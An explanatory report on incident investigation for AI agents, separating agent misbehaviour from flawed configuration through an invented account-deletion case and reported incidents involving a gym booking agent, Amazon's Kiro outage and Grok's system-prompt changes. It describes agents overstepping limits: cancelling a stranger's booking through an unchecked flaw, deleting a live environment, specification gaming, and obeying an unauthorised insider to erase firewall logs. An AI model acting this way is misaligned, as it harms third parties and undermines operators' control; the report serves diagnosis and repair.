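# Telling agent misbehaviour from a flawed configuration in incident investigations

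## The question an investigator faces

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software and tools so that it can act over many steps without a human directing each one. Companies use agents to write software, compile research and make purchases, and agents occasionally cause damage. Investigators then have to find out whether the agent departed from its instructions, which is misbehaviour, or did what its instructions, permissions and settings led it to do, in which case the fault lies in a flawed configuration. Configuration here means everything people set about an agent, apart from training the model. A single incident can involve both misbehaviour and a flawed configuration.

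In an invented example, a company instructs its agent to delete inactive customer accounts overnight. The agent's configuration defines "inactive" as 30 days without a login, but the company meant 365. The agent's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every task it receives, forbids deleting an account with an open order unless a person approves. By morning the agent has deleted 412 accounts. Of these, 380 fit the 30-day rule and had no open order, and the other 32 had open orders.

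No single answer to whether the agent misbehaved covers all 412 deletions. With the 380, the agent applied the rule it had, and the mistake was a number in its settings. Any of those customers who had stayed away for more than a year also fit the rule the company meant. The 32 look like a breach of a plain prohibition, but the count alone can't establish that, because a person may have approved them or the agent may never have received the information that the orders were open. Blaming the agent for the whole night would leave the 30-day setting in place, while blaming only the setting would allow whatever went wrong with the 32 to happen again.

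### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can't access a customer database by itself. It acts on the database only through the harness, the code that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in detail, and the basic cycle is the same for an agent that deletes accounts.

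The harness first assembles the input, which in Codex is a list containing a system message, definitions of the available tools, instructions, a description of what the agent may do and where it is running, and finally the user's request. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight it should have relative to the others. The model then outputs either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call. The request is only text that names a tool and supplies the details, such as the deletion tool and one customer's account. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the list and sends the whole list back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a closing message.

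Bolin says a model could make hundreds of tool calls in answer to one request, and the invented agent would need at least 412 if its tool took one account at a time. Every model has a limit on how much text it can handle at once, called its context window, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version when it grows past a set length. Late in the night, a model may therefore be working from a condensed version of what it received in the evening. This is another reason an investigator has to ask what was in the input at the moment of each deletion.

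### Who sets each part

Three parties shape what the agent does. The developer is the company that trains the model, the operator is the organisation that sets up the agent and runs it for its own purposes, and the user gives it a task. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how its Claude models should behave, makes the same division, with operators usually giving instructions through the system prompt. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the equivalent document for OpenAI's models, instructions come from OpenAI, "developers" and users, where "developers" means the parties this report calls operators.

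A party's role depends on what it does, so one organisation can hold two roles. The invented company is the operator, and the employee who gave the overnight instruction was acting as the user. Anthropic also notes that some operators run automated pipelines with no human user.

| Part of the agent | Who usually sets it | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer, through training | How the agent takes "inactive" or "unless a person approves" |
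| System prompt | Operator | The ban on deleting accounts with open orders |
| Other settings | Operator | Inactive means 30 days |
| Tools and permissions | Operator, sometimes with tools from outside suppliers | A deletion tool that works on live accounts |
| Harness | Developer, operator or outside supplier | The code that passes account data to the model and runs the deletions |
| Task | User | Delete inactive accounts overnight |
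| Tool results | Nobody directly: they come from the systems the agent uses | Login dates and order status |

The parties' roles are harder to separate than a table suggests. Bolin explains that in Codex, the customer's client software determines the tools and instructions, while OpenAI's server determines the content of the system message and the order of these first items. If nobody supplies an instructions file, Codex uses the model's default instructions. An operator can therefore be running an agent on text that it didn't write and may never have read.

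The trouble can start in any of these parts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a case from May 2025 in which a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The paper also describes how a programming agent might fail to fix a bug because its harness doesn't show it all the error messages. The harness could also have caused the 32 deletions. If it dropped the order status before the data reached the model, the model had a rule about open orders but couldn't tell which accounts it applied to.

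It also matters whether a rule is an instruction, which is text the model takes into account, or a permission, which is a limit that software enforces whatever the model produces. Codex uses both. A message describes to the model the restricted area where it may run commands, and separate software keeps it there. But that restriction covers only Codex's own command tool, and Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. If the invented company put its rule on open orders only in the system prompt, the deletion tool would have carried out all 32 requests with or without approval.

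*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that a misconfiguration or an unintentionally inherited role can leave an agent able to delete critical records. The agencies advise requiring human approval before such deletions, and they want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. So even if the invented agent did break its rule 32 times, its operator may have left it able to do so. Both findings can be true, and they call for different repairs.

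### Why ordinary software rarely raises the question

If the company had used a conventional script, a programmer could have opened it, found the number 30 and seen why 380 accounts were deleted. If the script had also deleted accounts with open orders, the programmer could have found the missing or faulty check in the code. A script's code fixes what it does, so there is no question of whether it interpreted its instructions reasonably, although its failures can be hard to reproduce when the timing of events plays a part or the data is corrupt. A model has to interpret its instructions, and developers want it to do so with some freedom. Anthropic, for example, asks Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request and to seek clarification when the request is truly ambiguous. Prompts that appear identical can also lead to different actions, and the Australian Signals Directorate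 and its partners give three reasons for this: randomness in the model's output, differences in what the context window holds, and changes in the agent's surroundings.

Investigators can't trace the model's share of the outcome to a line of code, either. OpenAI publishes a document describing how it intends its models to behave, partly so that people can tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", and gives several reasons why the models still fall short of it. Training may lag behind the latest version of the document or accidentally teach something contrary to it, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently when circumstances change. Even the developer may not know what caused a behaviour. Ezell and colleagues recount how OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.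 OpenAI's tentative explanation was that several changes to training, which had each looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

### What counts as an incident

Some definitions of "incident" partly specify its cause. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definition from a federal law on information security. The definition covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", and violations of law, security policy or rules of acceptable use. Every example the guide lists involves an attacker. The 380 deletions fit this definition badly because the company owned the database and had authorised the agent to delete from it. Whether they broke any policy depends on what the company had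 written down about inactive accounts. The 32 fit better, provided that the system prompt counts as policy and that nobody approved them. A response team that stuck to this definition would need some of its findings before it could declare an incident.

Ezell and colleagues use a wider definition: an incident is an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. This covers all 412 deletions, at least where a customer or the company lost something as a result, and it doesn't require a particular cause. They also quote the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system can lead to an incident, so the system need not have malfunctioned. The OECD uses a separate term, "hazard", for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The 30-day setting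 would have been a hazard on the afternoon before the deletions. The wider definition is a better starting point for an investigation into cause because the inquiry can open before anyone knows who was at fault.

### Where the question falls in the response

In their guide, Nelson and colleagues group the work on a live incident under three headings: Detect, Respond and Recover. The previous edition had a four-phase cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident review. Neither scheme makes the search for a cause a separate stage. For incidents involving agents, it is clearer to separate five stages: detection, containment, diagnosis, repair and return to service.

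In the invented case, detection is when someone notices that accounts are missing. Containment means stopping further harm before the cause is known, which the company can do by suspending the agent or taking away its permission to delete. It can also begin restoring the lost accounts from a backup, if it has one. For diagnosis, which comes next, Nelson and colleagues ask investigators to establish the sequence of events, the systems involved in each, and the underlying causes. Repair is the change that removes the cause, and the guide recommends making it before a restored system goes back into production.

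Responders can therefore contain an incident before they know its cause, but not repair it. Real responses are less orderly than a sequence of five stages. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough investigation may delay the return to normal, and they leave each organisation to decide how to balance the two.

The 380 deletions are quick to diagnose. Once the investigators have confirmed that the agent was running with the 30-day value that night, someone changes it to 365. The 32 deletions could have several causes, each needing a different repair. If the order status never reached the model, the harness needs fixing. If another instruction seemed to override the ban, the operator should rewrite the prompt. If the model had the rule and the order status but still requested the deletions without approval, the operator can build a compulsory check into the deletion tool, but only the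 developer can retrain the model. The check might be worth adding whatever the cause, though it would not fix a harness that loses data or a model that disregards its other instructions. Until the investigators know the cause, the company must either keep the agent switched off, at a growing cost, or put it back to work with the fault possibly still present.

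## What separates misbehaviour from a flawed configuration

To choose the right repair, the invented company's investigators need to find where the agent's actions departed from what the company intended. Two configurations lie between the intention and the action: the written one, and the one in force when the agent acted, which may differ from it. Investigators can therefore compare the company's intention with the written configuration, the written configuration with the one in force, and the one in force with what the agent did.

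### The three comparisons

When the written configuration doesn't express what the operator meant, the specification is at fault. An agent can follow such a configuration exactly and still cause trouble. The Star's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) reports a mild case at the supermarket chain Woolworths. Its assistant, Olive, appeared to misbehave, but Woolworths said it had programmed Olive to respond that way. Years earlier, a team member had written several replies about birthdays to make Olive more personal, and the company removed them after customer feedback. Woolworths presumably liked the replies when they were new, so investigators also have to decide which point in time to use when judging what the operator intended.

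When the written configuration is right but the agent ran under a different one, the fault lies in deployment. Someone may have corrected the system prompt without restarting the agent, or the harness may cut off the end of a long prompt. An employee's role, the named set of permissions attached to an account, may allow more than its description suggests.

An agent misbehaves only when it breaks the instructions it actually had, or acts in a way that no reasonable reading of them supports. An investigator who compares the agent's conduct with the prompt on file, rather than with the configuration in force at the time, may blame it for ignoring a rule it never received.

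| Comparison | Fault that a mismatch reveals | The 380 deletions | The 32 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant against written | Specification | Mismatch: the company meant 365 days and wrote 30 | The ban on deleting accounts with open orders matches what the company meant |
| Written against in force | Deployment | Match, if the agent ran with the 30-day value | Unknown: the ban or the order status may not have reached the model |
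| In force against done | Misbehaviour | Match | Unknown: a person may have approved |

The 380 belong under specification only if the investigators find a record from before that night showing that the company meant 365. Without such a record, they can't rule out that the company chose 365 the next morning.

The 32 are harder to place because the same symptom can come from different faults. If the company designed the harness to pass on the order status and it failed to, that is a deployment fault. If nobody designed it to, the specification left out something the ban depended on. The 32 count as misbehaviour only if the ban and the order status both reached the model and nobody approved the deletions. Two faults can also affect the same account. A customer with an open order who last logged in 60 days earlier would have been safe under the rule the company meant, so the wrong number exposed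 the account to deletion and a separate fault kept the ban from protecting it.

### Older distinctions from engineering

Engineers made most of these distinctions long before anyone built AI agents. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates faults, errors and failures. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the invented example, the number 30 is a fault that lay dormant until the overnight run used it. The error arose when the run marked accounts for deletion that the company wanted to keep. The failure occurred when the first of those accounts was deleted, and a person could still have intervened before then.

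In the paper, service is correct when it fulfils the system's function, meaning what people intend the system to do. A system can therefore fail by departing from its written specification, or by complying with a specification that describes the function badly. People may recognise the second kind of failure only from its consequences, and failures can be, in the paper's words, "subjective and disputable". The company's claim about 365 days is disputable in this way.

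The same paper distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system has the properties required of it, from validation, which checks the specification itself. A test team that verified the invented agent against the 30-day rule would have passed it, and the 380 deletions would still have followed. Validation would have meant asking the company whether it wanted to lose customers after a month's absence. The first comparison is a form of validation, and the third is a form of verification carried out after the harm.

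What counts as the fault also depends on where investigators draw the boundary of the system. Avižienis and colleagues explain that a component's failure is a fault from the standpoint of the larger system. Suppose the model did disregard the ban on deleting accounts with open orders. Its developer and the operator could both describe the events accurately and still name different causes. The developer would see a failure of the model and look for the cause in training, while the operator would see one faulty component in an agent whose deletion tool also lacked a check of its own.

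### Two standards for the agent's conduct

The third comparison needs a standard for deciding whether an action matches the instructions. One candidate is literal conformity, under which the agent behaved properly if it did what the words required and nothing they forbade. The other is what a competent person would have done with the same instructions, tools and information.

Under a standard of literal conformity, two investigators reading the same text will usually agree, and operators have a reason to write carefully. But no operator can list every act an agent should avoid, and any act the text leaves out is excused. The standard also doesn't account for the freedom developers want a model to have in interpreting instructions.

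The competent-person standard relies on judgment to fill the gaps. Institutions already assess people in a similar way. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish accidental mistakes from those caused by incompetence, and they expect that a board of inquiry or a court will often have to decide whether a harmful mistake was malpractice. Because investigators already know about the damage, they may credit their imagined competent person with foresight that nobody had. They can reduce this hindsight bias by giving the instructions to several experienced people who don't know the outcome and asking what they would do.

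The standards agree on many actions. A competent clerk with a 30-day rule and no reason to doubt it would have deleted the 380 accounts too. If the clerk had seen that many of these customers had bought something the previous month, asking the manager would have been sensible, although the text didn't require it.

The standards lead to different conclusions about specification gaming, which means meeting a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they would force a restart. Read literally, the agent did its job, and the fault belongs to whoever left security out of the goal. But a competent administrator would have known that the organisation wanted the system to be safe as well as running. By that standard the agent misbehaved,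 even though a better goal might have prevented it.

The two standards also give different results when an order comes from someone without authority. Suppose a trainee in the invented company's warehouse had told the agent to go ahead with the 32. The prompt required only that a person approve, so the agent would have met the literal condition. A competent clerk who knew who was speaking would have asked whether a trainee could approve it. If the harness labelled every message as coming from "the user", the agent could not have told a trainee from a manager, and it would not have misbehaved under either standard.

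### Silent instructions: the gym booking

Instructions often don't mention the act that causes harm. In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on Andrew, an AI firm employee who had asked his agent to book a gym class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, with one of Anthropic's Claude models. Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026) reports that the agent booked him into classes weeks further ahead than the gym normally allowed. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and raised this with the agent. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person in first place. It reported that Andrew had moved from fourth to third. He asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't.

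Published accounts differ on what he had asked. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up the list, whereas AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber-security response organisation, reports that he asked whether it could improve his position. Read literally, the first version is an order, which the agent would have carried out by a means he hadn't ruled out. The second is a question, so the agent would have gone beyond the request, because it could have answered without cancelling anything.

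The wording matters much less to the competent-person standard. A human assistant who found that the only way up the list was to cancel a stranger's place would have told Andrew so and stopped. The early bookings are less clear-cut. If the website accepted a date two months away, an assistant might reasonably have thought that the gym allowed it, but one who had to work around a limit would have known that it didn't. Axios writes that the agent exploited a security flaw, which favours the second interpretation.

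Under the competent-person standard, an omission is the operator's fault only if a competent person would have needed the missing words. Andrew meant "by fair means" and didn't say so, but nobody needs written instructions not to cancel a stranger's booking. An investigator could still attribute the whole incident to the first comparison, since Avižienis and colleagues count omissions among the faults a specification can have. Without the competent-person standard, however, that argument would apply to any harmful act that nobody thought to forbid.

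On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) presented the case as an example of goal misalignment and specification gaming. It also wrote that ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and exploitable software weaknesses can make such actions more likely. The agency was right not to treat these as competing explanations. The booking system's missing check was a fault in software that Andrew didn't control, and the system's owner should repair it. The missing check made the cancellation possible, but it doesn't explain why an agent that Andrew had asked for help with his own booking cancelled someone else's.

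### The Kiro outage

An outage at Amazon in mid-December 2025 raises the same issue, but the parties dispute its cause and little of the evidence is public. It hit Cost Explorer, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, that lets customers track their spending. The Financial Times reported on the outage in February 2026, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report and Amazon's replies. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the outage lasted 13 hours and came after engineers had allowed Kiro, a programming agent that Amazon develops, sells and uses itself, to make certain changes. They said the agent had decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service's software runs.

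Amazon rejected this account in a public statement. It attributed what it called a brief interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that the event had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. The Standard carried a Reuters report in which an AWS spokesperson said the region was in mainland China. The Financial Times also described a second incident, involving another Amazon AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

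Amazon conceded that AI tools were involved but called this a coincidence. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The most important fact in the dispute therefore rests on anonymous sources.

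If those sources are right, there is a strong case that the agent's conduct was part of the cause. Engineers gave Kiro a problem to fix on a system that customers were using, and it chose a remedy that took the system down. Nobody has claimed that the engineers told it to delete anything. A competent engineer would normally treat deleting a live environment as a last resort and would warn colleagues first. One senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". That remark also criticises the engineers, but it makes sense only if people inside AWS already thought an unattended agent might do something like this.

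Amazon also has a strong case. AWS told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, and users configure which actions it may take. A properly limited role should have blocked the deletion whether a person or an agent requested it. Engineers do sometimes rebuild an environment from scratch, so the remedy wasn't absurd in itself. The Financial Times' own reporting supports part of this case. The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers didn't need the second person's approval normally required for such changes. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody, "AI or not", should have that much access without peer review.

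Amazon made peer review mandatory only after the outage. A second reviewer can stop a careless engineer as well as a badly behaved agent, so Amazon would have had reason to add this safeguard whichever caused the outage. This weakens The Decoder's argument that the decision is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of user error.

The three comparisons leave much open. "Broader permissions than expected" means that the permissions in force differed from those Amazon intended. Someone may have written the role too broadly, or the role on file may have been correct while a different one was running. There is even less evidence for the third comparison. Amazon hasn't published the task that the engineer gave Kiro, and its statements, including its remark about authorisation, don't establish whether Kiro requested authorisation before deleting the environment. The engineer may have switched such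 requests off, which would be a matter of configuration. If the engineer saw a request to delete the environment and approved it, a person made the decision. If Kiro went ahead without a request that its settings required, either its harness was faulty or the agent found a way around it.

### Whether a permission can be the cause

Critics of Amazon's explanation can object that a permission explains why an act was possible but not why the agent chose it. The role that let Kiro delete the environment presumably also let it change a single setting or leave everything alone, so the role can't explain why Kiro chose deletion. Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. A vulnerability usually has to be present before the harm can occur, but something else must act on it. By this definition, the misconfigured role is a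 vulnerability, and Amazon has named one of at least two contributing causes.

The objection is weaker if the engineer told Kiro to rebuild the environment or approved the deletion when asked. A person would then have made the choice, the agent's conduct would explain little, and Amazon's account would be nearly complete. The dispute depends on what the engineer instructed and approved, but the public has not seen the instruction or any approval.

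Amazon replied that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". That is true, but it doesn't establish what happened in December. A person with the invented company's deletion tool could also have removed the 32 accounts with open orders, but investigators would still need to find out why the agent removed them.

Amazon's reply would be stronger if it meant that an ordinary engineer or a conventional tool, given the same task and role, *would probably* have deleted the environment too. In that case the agent's choice would have made no difference, and the agent would have met the competent-person standard. Amazon has published no evidence for this stronger claim, though repeating the task with the same role could provide some. The company did say it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That claim is about how often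 mistakes occur across many tasks, and an agent with a good average record can still have caused a particular outage.

The reply is sound advice about repair. Narrowing the role and requiring a second reviewer protect AWS from hasty engineers, faulty scripts and agents, and Amazon could do both without first settling the argument about Kiro. But if Kiro tends to delete environments when a smaller change would do, that tendency remains wherever it has legitimate permission to delete them. Amazon's customers use Kiro under roles that Amazon doesn't set. But if deletion was a sensible response to the task, retraining the model would not fix anything.

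Amazon has blamed software in other cases. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the company attributed a larger, 15-hour outage in October 2025 to a bug in its automation software. A misconfigured role, like a bug, is easier to demonstrate than an agent's poor choice, whether or not it was the only cause.

A similar argument followed outages on Amazon's shopping website in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious incidents in one week, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. Amazon said only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The Financial Times reported that an internal document at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents,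 and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting on the outages.

Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon also called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Weak limits can explain the size of the damage, but the error began with the agent's advice. The outdated wiki suggests a specification fault, because the text no longer matched what the company wanted its engineers to do. The agent also erred if the page carried an old date or a warning, because a competent engineer would have checked before relying on it. If the page looked current, the agent drew a reasonable conclusion from bad information.

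The public evidence on Kiro supports a finding that the configuration was flawed, which Amazon admits. It neither establishes nor rules out that the agent misbehaved, so the evidence Amazon has published is too weak to support the conclusion "not AI". Neither side's account excludes the other's, and Avižienis and colleagues observe that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to result from several coexisting faults.

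### How official categories sort such cases

Public bodies have begun to classify these incidents, with inconsistent results. Entries in the OECD's AI incident monitor carry AI-generated summaries and don't represent the OECD's official views. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) explains its label by stating that the AI system "was used and misused", which suggests that a person was at fault, whereas Australia's cyber agency saw the agent's behaviour as the problem. The monitor's entry on Kiro, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), attributes the outage to the tool's "malfunction", which Amazon denies.

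More careful work can blur the line as well. In their guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance divide the security risks of agents into five categories:

- **Privilege risks** come from agents that hold more access than they need, or from attackers who take over an agent's identity.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from insecure set-up, such as checking permissions only when the system starts.
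- **Behaviour risks** are the ways in which agents may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable.
- **Structural risks** arise from the connections among agents, tools and outside systems.
- **Accountability risks** arise because it can be hard to trace what caused an action.

The agencies illustrate behaviour risks with an agent that installs software updates on a company's devices. The company has given it broad permission to write to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", which record network traffic and could help expose an intruder. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. The agencies explain that its permissions allow the deletion even when the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group.

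That explanation describes a configuration flaw. The scenario also fits what the agencies call a "confused deputy", in which a user with few privileges gets a highly privileged agent to do something the user couldn't do directly. The agencies define that pattern under privilege risks, but filing the scenario under behaviour is consistent with their definitions, because that category includes agents that people can exploit. The guidance helps organisations anticipate problems, and for that purpose a risk can fall under several headings. However, an investigator who treated the heading as a diagnosis might retrain the model and leave the permission in place.

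The three comparisons give a more useful answer. The company wanted an agent to install patches but gave it access to the firewall logs, so there is a specification fault whatever else investigators find. Judged on literal conformity, the agent did nothing wrong, because it carried out the request it received. A competent technician who could tell that the request came from a colleague outside the IT group would have refused to delete security records. The agencies don't specify whether the agent had that information. If it didn't, the company needs to restrict the permission and have the harness check each requester's authority. If the agent knew that the requester lacked authority and deleted the logs anyway, it misbehaved, and the developer also has a fault to fix.

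## Recovering the configuration that was in force

Two of the three comparisons depend on the configuration in force when the agent acted, and operators often can't reconstruct it afterwards. tianpan.co's *Agent Incident Forensics*, an engineering blog post, gives the example of a customer who finds a six-day-old refund that they never requested. The company's log names the refund agent, but the company doesn't know what led to the refund. In the six days since, staff have edited the prompt four times, the finance department has switched to a cheaper model provider, and someone has rebuilt the index of documents that the agent searches. The harness had also trimmed the conversation to fit the context window.

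### The layers and where their evidence lies

A configuration has at least nine layers. Investigators have to recover each one separately, because different organisations hold the evidence and lose it in different ways.

| Layer | Where the evidence lies | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and sampling settings | The operator's request logs, and the developer's servers for the exact version | Nobody logs the settings, or the developer retires the model |
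| Developer's own instructions | The developer's servers | The developer changes them without telling operators |
| System prompt | The operator's code repository or settings page | Someone edits the text in place |
| Tool descriptions | The operator's code, or an outside supplier's server | The supplier updates the tool |
| Permissions and inherited roles | The operator's access-control system and its cloud provider's logs | An administrator corrects the role, or temporary access expires |
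| Stored memory | The database that holds the agent's notes from earlier sessions | The agent overwrites a note, or a user deletes it |
| Retrieved documents | The operator's search index, or the website the agent read | Someone edits the page or rebuilds the index |
| Feature flags | The system that switches functions on for some users and not others | The system keeps only the current value |
| Harness code | The repository and release records of whoever supplies it | An automatic update replaces it |

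Sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the model's choice of words, are easy to overlook. The best known is temperature. At higher temperatures, the model picks less likely words more often. According to tianpan.co, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.4 materially changes the spread of outputs, and almost nobody tracks these settings as carefully as prompts. An investigator who tries to reproduce an incident at the wrong temperature may conclude that the model has improved when only the setting differs.

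Ezell and colleagues note that a developer's system prompt applies in the developer's own product but may be absent when other software calls the model directly. They cite a line that Anthropic added to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt in September 2024, telling the model not to describe events after its training cutoff as unverified or as rumours. Two records may therefore name the same model even though it was running under different standing instructions.

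Losing the documents an agent retrieved can make it impossible to tell whether the agent or its configuration was at fault. Air Canada's chatbot quoted a refund policy that other pages on the airline's website contradicted. According to tianpan.co, only a copy of what the search returned can establish whether the model made the policy up or received the wrong document. Investigators also need to know what a tool failed to return. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that looks up order histories through a service with a cap on requests, and gives generic advice whenever it reaches the cap. If the invented company's order system had such a cap, the agent could have stopped seeing open orders partway through the night without anyone changing a setting.

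Containment can also destroy evidence. An administrator who discovers that an agent has too much access should narrow its role at once. But investigators will then find only the corrected role, unless someone exported the old one first or the access-control system keeps past versions.

### Why the file in the repository is not proof

A code repository preserves earlier versions of a prompt, but the stored prompt is often only a template. xAI, for example, publishes the prompts for its Grok chatbot as Jinja templates. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces a copy that includes a line about web search unless search is disabled, and lines about memory only if memory is enabled. Two people can therefore ask Grok the same question on the same day and get answers produced under different instructions from the same file. To know which instructions applied, an investigator needs the values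 of those settings for the user involved at the time of the incident.

Roles can also vary, because an agent may inherit its permissions from the person who starts it, as Amazon's AI tools reportedly did before the Kiro outage. If the invented agent worked like this, it could delete customer accounts when a database administrator started it but not when a trainee did, even though every file describing the agent stayed the same. The investigators would need to know who started it that night and what that person's account allowed at the time, including any access through group membership.

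Hosted models run on the developer's servers, so the operator's repository doesn't contain them. The operator can record the name of the version it requested but can't inspect the model behind the name, and the developer may withdraw it. Simon Willison (2026) reproduces xAI's notice retiring eight models, including Grok 3, from its API on 15 May 2026. A user complained of getting less than two weeks' notice, which would leave an investigator very little time to rerun an incident on one of those models.

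### Grok in May 2025

In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, which replies to people who mention it on the social network X, led it to bring South African politics into unrelated conversations. The case shows how little outsiders can establish without the text of the prompt. In a statement that VentureBeat quotes at length, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the X bot's prompt took place at about 3:15 a.m. PST on 14 May. Even the hour is ambiguous, because California was on daylight time by then. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and circumvented the company's review process.

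The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions until late the next day, when it published an explanation. It said Grok had followed an instruction that it should never have received. This is plausible, because such an instruction would explain why Grok kept raising a single subject, even when asked about a baseball player's salary.

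But xAI didn't publish the instruction, name the employee or explain how the change had got past review. The only account of the wording came from Grok, which told users that its prompt contained an instruction to accept "white genocide" as real and to reflect this view even in answers to unrelated questions. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cautions that Grok's account isn't reliable, because language models often make things up. Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and xAI attributed this to the same change. An instruction about South Africa would not obviously have that effect, and outsiders couldn't check xAI's claim without reading the instruction.

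xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### Grok in July 2025

Less than two months later, the published prompts proved misleading. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had added to the public prompt an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 10 July, the PolitiFact article *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) linked the replies to that update, a reasonable inference from the public file. The next day, xAI gave a different explanation.

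Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of xAI's statement. *Groks instructies*, an unsigned repost, has a longer version that matches Engadget's text where the two overlap. According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July changed code "upstream" of the bot. The new code appended "deprecated" instructions to the model's input. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m., so the instructions were in force for roughly 16 hours.

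xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". It said that no other service using its Grok models had the problem. It also ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which of them matter, and these singled out three of the appended instructions. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and another to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI deleted the whole appended set and then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the offensive replies, to confirm that the problem was gone.

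The good behaviour of xAI's other services is limited evidence that the appended lines were the cause, because those services also differed from the X bot in their standing prompts and in what people fed them. The ablations are better evidence, but xAI gave no figures for how often offensive replies appeared with and without each line. If xAI's finding is right, the lines were necessary for the behaviour, but that doesn't rule out a fault in the model. None of the appended instructions mentions Hitler or Jews, and a competent person who received them wouldn't have praised Hitler to keep a conversation lively. xAI said that the lines "undesirably steered" Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances, and Elon Musk, who runs the company, had written on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". The evidence fits a deployment fault that exposed a weakness in the model.

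Outsiders could check only part of this. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that the line about offending people doesn't appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company updated by hand. xAI's account could still be true, because the company began publishing prompts only in May, and an instruction dropped before then would never have been in the repository. But anyone relying on the public file was reading a different configuration from the one in force. xAI's statement is also inexact, since it quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context" and none of the listed lines contains that wording.

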